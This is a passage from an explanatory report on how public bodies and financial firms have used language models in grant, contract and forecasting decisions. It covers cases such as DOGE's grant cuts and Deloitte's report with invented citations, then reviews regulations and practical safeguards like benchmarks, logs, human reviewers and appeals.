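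The government's strongest argument on appeal might have little to do with AI. It contends that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court sided with the government on parts of that argument in two emergency orders in 2025. McMahon distinguished those orders because they concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, while hers involved the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority. A higher court could disagree with her about where the case belongs without approving of what DOGE did.

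### Other government cases

#### Veterans' contracts

DOGE also used language models to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program in early 2025 that labelled such contracts "munchable". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it that June. Unlike Fox, Lavingia gave the model some definitions and told it not to label direct patient care as munchable. But the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model had little information about how the department worked.

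The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A person who opened one of those contracts could have spotted the error quickly, but judging whether a hospital needs a service requires knowledge of the hospital. Lavingia accepted that the program made mistakes and said that nobody should simply follow its output. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The flags don't prove that the program caused the cancellations, and nobody has published an error rate for its judgements.

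#### Deloitte's report in Australia

Deloitte used a language model in a review for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the review, which examined the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

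Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o and kept 127 of the original 141 sources. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the report's recommendations stood. The recommendations may be sound even though some references were false. But the department had paid for an independent check of a system that affects people's benefits, and neither it nor Deloitte had caught false references that one outside reader found. The department also couldn't have planned a check for this kind of error if it didn't know that Deloitte had used a model.

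#### Tests before use

Some public bodies have tested models on preparatory work for decisions before relying on them. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, had its staff and Meta's Llama 2 70B summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that a model had written some of the summaries gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. They also thought the model's summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the originals.

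The Llama 2 test used only five documents, and the model is now long out of date. A British test in 2025 had better results. The government's AI team compared its Consult tool with officials in sorting more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported nearly identical results. The team was assessing its own product, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence. Still, both tests compared the model with people doing the same task. DOGE could have made the same kind of comparison in an afternoon, with a sample of 50 grant applications and the NEH staff who knew them.

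### How such cases come to light

The public learned of the three failures largely by luck. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. Neither those documents nor the notices to grant holders mentioned ChatGPT. About 3,700 more documents came out after McMahon ordered a fuller search. Before seeing them, she had thought the claim that DOGE lacked authority was unlikely to succeed. A journalist brought the veterans' program to light by obtaining its code, and an academic who knew the subject found the Deloitte errors by reading the references.

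These cases can't show how often governments use language models in spending decisions, or what share of those uses go wrong. An official who uses a model to compare bids, checks its work and makes a sound choice gives nobody a reason to sue or write an article. An official who follows a bad recommendation may also go unnoticed if the result looks ordinary, as a slightly wrong budget usually does. Invented references and a whaling museum classed as DEI are easy to recognise as errors, so reported cases probably overrepresent obvious mistakes relative to plausible ones. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor would have to check a random sample from a full list of the decisions in which an agency used a model.

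## Rules and safeguards

The humanities ruling set no standard for testing a language model before relying on it. Regulators have begun to address that gap, mostly by imposing duties on particular uses. The same model can therefore be subject to strict duties when it scores a loan applicant and to none when it forecasts inflation.

### American banks

Banks depended on statistical models long before language models, and their regulators developed the most detailed practices for checking such models. From 2011 to April 2026, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. Each bank kept an inventory of its models, with the purpose and known limits of each. Before a model was used, people who had not built it validated it by examining its assumptions and comparing its output with real outcomes, and they kept monitoring it afterwards. They also had to be able to force changes, which the regulators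 called "effective challenge". This depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). For example, a competent analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model still has the wrong incentives.

On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge but lets banks decide how to carry them out. It gives the rigour of the review priority over organisational structure, whereas the old text described at length how to separate validators from developers. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from a threshold of $1 billion. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they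 can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a random forest that forecasts inflation for an American bank, but not a language model that does the same. If a bank has a language model score news articles and a regression turn the scores into a forecast, the guidance seems to apply only to the regression. Banks have to choose controls for the language model under their general risk management. This gap may soon matter more, as Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, as expecting that banks may consider using such systems more widely "for material financial decisions".

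In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance, the regulators promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by late November 2026. A different request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

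#### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging generative and agentic AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence". It sorts uses into four tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the system acts, and similar factors. The sophistication of the technology matters little. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. The humanities case supports this approach because it involved only an ordinary chatbot.

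Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that, under the framework, a human reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject, change or halt an action, and that too many approval requests can make the review ineffective. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a model once may not be enough when its output varies and its supplier can change it.

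The framework is sensible, but it creates no duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which covers only the institutions that the OCC supervises. However, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that examiners from the three federal regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down.

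### Investment advice

American law regulates financial advisers the same way whatever tools they use. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, who must understand the client's circumstances and give advice in the client's best interest. Brokers have a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest, which also requires them to consider reasonably available alternatives. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in 2025.

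A firm that passes on a portfolio recommended by a model must therefore have its own grounds for thinking that the portfolio suits the client. The model's recommendation does not count as grounds, especially if the firm has never measured how much risk the model tends to recommend.

It is unsettled whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is an investment adviser when someone asks the chatbot for advice directly. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who advise others about securities for compensation, but it exempts publishers of impersonal advice. The Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). A chatbot's answer tailored to a user's age, salary and savings looks more like personal advice than like a newsletter.

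### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on a list of "high-risk" uses. The table compares that list with the uses covered so far in this report.

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Deciding a person's eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Setting a person's life or health insurance premium | Yes |
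| Advising a person on investments | No |
| Dividing a public budget among services or organisations | No |
| Forecasting inflation or growth | No |

For listed uses, the supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias and override it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep logs for at least six months. People who suffer a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A supplier can avoid them if the system only does preparatory work that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

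The act therefore does not cover investment advice or budgeting as such. Investment firms still have to meet the suitability rules in MiFID II, and the European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that management remains responsible even when staff use an outside chatbot without management's knowledge. The act leaves a real gap for budgets, since a finance ministry could adopt a model's division of social spending, which affects millions of people, with fewer duties under the act than a bank has when it scores one borrower's credit. One reason for the difference is that a parliament can debate a budget while a borrower deals with the bank alone, but parliament can debate a model's influence on the budget only if it knows about it.

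The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions about people made solely by automated means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A forecast of whether someone will repay can therefore legally count as the decision to refuse them a loan, even when a human signs the refusal letter.

### Britain and Singapore

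Britain has no financial rules specifically for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority relies on general duties, including one to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that holds named senior managers accountable for their areas. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles define a model to include qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model fits this definition more easily than the American one, which requires "quantitative estimates".

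The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance is a useful factor for language models because it can vary widely between users. An economist who reads a model's forecast alongside five others relies on it much less than a small firm with no other forecast.

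### American federal agencies

The White House budget office set binding rules for federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects in writing, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer appeals where appropriate. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

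Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. The agency reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the output supplies the justification for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without formally making the decision.

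His objection is strong. The experiments with pension savers showed that people who make the final choice themselves can still be strongly influenced by the model they consult. It is also circular to excuse a tool from testing because an official reviews it, since only a test could show whether the review works. Vought's memorandum itself provides that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

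The memorandum does not bind cities or states, and its reach varies across federal agencies. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and differed widely in how many they called high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### Safeguards for the forecast

Few of these rules bind people who ask a language model for an economic forecast or a budget, so much depends on the precautions that organisations choose to take.

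#### Outcomes after the cutoff

To prevent look-ahead bias, an organisation should judge a model's forecasts only on outcomes that occurred after the model's training data ended, preferably by recording each forecast before the outcome occurs. When the test uses past events, the model must have no web access, because a search could retrieve the result. Vought recommends that agencies check whether suppliers have trained their systems on the test data. That risk is a good reason to keep test questions private.

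Checking a model's forecasts against outcomes takes time, and the supplier may replace the model before enough outcomes arrive. An office that forecasts attendance at 90 local projects learns faster than a central bank that forecasts inflation, though one bad winter could affect all 90 projects, so their results are not independent tests.

#### A simple benchmark

A model can have a small error because the period was calm. To detect this, the organisation runs a simple forecast alongside, such as no change or the usual seasonal figure, and calculates

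Skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error / benchmark's mean squared error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means the model is no more accurate than the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo's real-time inflation forecasts had a skill of about −6.3 against the Cleveland Fed's nowcast.

Comparing a model with a benchmark is only as informative as the benchmark, so somebody has to choose the benchmark before seeing the results. Simple benchmarks also tend to fail at turning points. A forecast of no change does well until inflation rises sharply, so its long record of beating the model could lead a bank to ignore the model when it correctly predicts the rise.

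#### Several models

Comparing models reveals how far an answer depends on the choice of supplier. Averaging them can also reduce the error, but by less than people may expect. If *k* models each have a typical error of *s* and no bias, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

*s*√(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ)

Averaging the forecasts of four models halves the error if the models' errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for models trained on much the same text, the error falls by only 8%. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies the cases that a person should examine. Using a second supplier also reduces dependence on a single firm, but it does not reduce the risk that many investors make the same trade.

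Choosing a model is also a policy decision. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for use by the City of Amsterdam. No model was best on every criterion, and models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at flagging questions they couldn't answer. City staff said in interviews that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-scoring model. For forecasting, a model that flags what it can't answer may be more useful than one that is right slightly more often.

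### Safeguards for the recommendation

#### Forecast and loss function in writing

The organisation asks the model only for a forecast with its uncertainty, states in writing how bad each kind of error would be, and calculates the recommendation from both. This stops the model from making a value judgement that nobody sees, and prevents the double safety margin in the shelter example.

The council can use this method without putting a single price on a night without shelter. If councillors can agree only that a missing place is between two and six times as bad as an empty one, the same forecast implies between about 109 and 121 places, and they can argue about that range. The method works badly when the consequences are hard to compare at all, and a precise-looking calculation can then hide the disagreement it was meant to expose. An official may also adjust the forecast to get the recommendation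 she wanted, so the people who make the forecast should not also decide how bad each error is.

#### A test of risk attitude at every update

An update can make a model bolder or more cautious without users being told. To catch this, the organisation keeps a fixed set of choices with stated returns and risks, gives them to the model before and after each update, and decides in advance how large a change would trigger a review. Suppose the old version takes the safer option in 60% of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the 5% significance level, the organisation needs about 350 answers from each version, which a program can collect quickly.

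A test of a model has to cover many different choices, since asking one question 350 times measures only the answers to that question. It should also use the format of the real task and include losses as well as gains. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, which gives the organisation time to test the next one.

#### Reordered and reworded prompts

Models favour options because of their place in a list, and how cautious a model's answer is can vary with the wording of the question. A user can ask again with the options reordered and the question reworded, then treat any answer that changes as undecided. For a choice between two portfolios, this takes four calls, one for each combination of two orders and two wordings.

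Asking a model the same question in several wordings removes the quirks of any one wording, but not a bias that they all share. If every wording omits an important fact, the answers will agree and be wrong. An analyst could also keep trying new wordings until one gives the answer she wants, so she should choose the wordings beforehand and report every result.

### Records, reviewers and appeals

In the humanities case, the government did not mention ChatGPT in its first account of its decision. A useful log would have included the full prompt, with any hidden instructions and retrieved documents, the model's version, the date, every answer, the reviewer's opinion before she saw the answer, and the final decision. The OCC similarly looks for records that let a bank reconstruct important actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

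A log doesn't show why the model gave its answer, and nobody can rerun the prompt on the same model once the supplier retires it. Logs also can't prevent problems unless somebody reads a sample of them. Because they can contain private information, an organisation has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

That job could go to a named official with the authority to refuse the model's advice and enough time to examine it. She would look for errors that no automatic check covers, such as a recommendation to close a clinic that looks redundant on paper but is the only one in its district. Her authority has to be real, unlike Michael McDonald's at the humanities agency. She will still miss some errors, so her employer should measure how many she catches and how much good advice she rejects.

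People affected by a decision often know facts that neither the model nor the official has. They need the actual reason for the decision, notice that a model contributed to it, and an appeal to someone who can change the result. A reason written by a model after the event doesn't count as the actual reason unless the official has checked it and decided on that basis. Appeals miss some errors, because people don't appeal against grants they should not have received, and groups with lawyers appeal more readily than groups without. Appeals also do little to correct a bad overall budget, which may leave everyone slightly worse off without giving anyone an obvious case.

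### A city grants budget

An imaginary city office distributes $4 million a year to community groups and receives 180 applications. It wants a language model to summarise the applications, forecast how many people each project would serve, and recommend which to fund.

#### Approval and testing

The council approves the summaries and forecasts but requires the office to calculate the recommendations from weights the council sets. In its approval, the council names the model's version, makes the head of grants responsible, and states when the office must stop using the model. The federal memorandum doesn't apply if the city is American. If the city is European, grants to organisations fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list, but the office would need a new approval and take on new duties if it began using the model to decide which residents receive essential benefits.

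The office then takes 60 projects that ended after the model's cutoff and gives the model their original applications, without web access. Its benchmark is the attendance each group promised multiplied by 0.8, because groups have usually reached about 80% of what they promised. Suppose the model's forecasts are closer to actual attendance by 6 people on average, and the difference varies between projects with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√60, or about 5 people, so the model's advantage could easily be luck. The office decides to use the benchmark for this year's grants and record the model's forecasts as well.

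#### The council's weights

A homework club and a lunch club for older people each ask the council for $40,000. The homework club is expected to reach 200 children and the lunch club 120 older people. The homework club ranks first if the council counts everyone equally, but the lunch club does if the council gives an older person more than 1.67 times the weight of a child, perhaps because older residents have fewer alternatives. That weight can't be determined by a forecast, so the council votes on it in public. The council also decides not to penalise projects just because their attendance is hard to predict, since the failure of one small grant among many does little harm to the city's finances.

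#### Decisions and appeals

Staff write down their own view of each application before they see the model's summary, then check the summary against the application. At 30 minutes each, 180 applications take 90 hours, so two officials need more than a week. The head of grants includes 30 summaries that each contain a deliberate mistake, and corrects these before any decision. If staff catch 24 of the mistakes, the detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

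Rejected groups are told the reason the official relied on and can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The office holds back 3% of the budget, or $120,000, so that money is left for groups that win their appeals.

#### The yearly review

A year later, the office compares the forecasts with actual attendance, counts successful appeals and publishes the results. However, it has attendance figures only for projects it funded. If the forecasts were too low for a certain kind of project, the office may have rejected those projects and will never discover the mistake. It could find some of these mistakes by drawing lots among applications close to the funding cutoff, as the British Academy has done for some research grants. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the office repeats the test on recent projects. If the model still can't beat the 0.8 rule after two years, the council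 stops using its forecasts but may keep the summaries.

### Cost and delay

These precautions cost money. In the example, staff would have read the applications anyway, so the extra work is mainly preparing the test, planting errors and hearing appeals. If that takes 100 hours at $60 an hour, it costs $6,000, or 0.15% of the budget. The same work would use 12% of a $50,000 fund, which is hard to justify. A small office would do better to use a simple rule, or to limit the model to summaries that somebody checks. It can also use other organizations' tests. Amsterdam has published its comparison of models for other public bodies, but a test of Dutch summaries is not evidence about attendance forecasts.

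Delay can also do harm. The personnel office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If a model does find children with lead poisoning sooner, each month of testing means some children are found later than they could have been. The harm from delay depends on how good the model is, which nobody knows before the test. In an emergency, an organisation can use the model on a small scale while testing continues. The American bank guidance allows use before validation if the bank watches the model more closely or limits its use, and Vought's memorandum allows pilots. Each exception needs an end date, because otherwise a pilot can become the permanent system without passing the test.

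Another objection is that nobody tests human officials this way. This is a fair criticism of how organisations treat people, and they can address it by giving staff the same past cases and scoring them by the same measure. If the model clearly does better, the office has a reason to rely on it more, though it would still have to decide whose loss function to use.

Strict rules may also lead employees to use chatbots secretly, pasting documents into private accounts that keep no record for their employer. An organisation can reduce this temptation by letting staff use an approved tool for everyday drafting with few formalities, while keeping full checks for uses that move money or affect somebody's rights.
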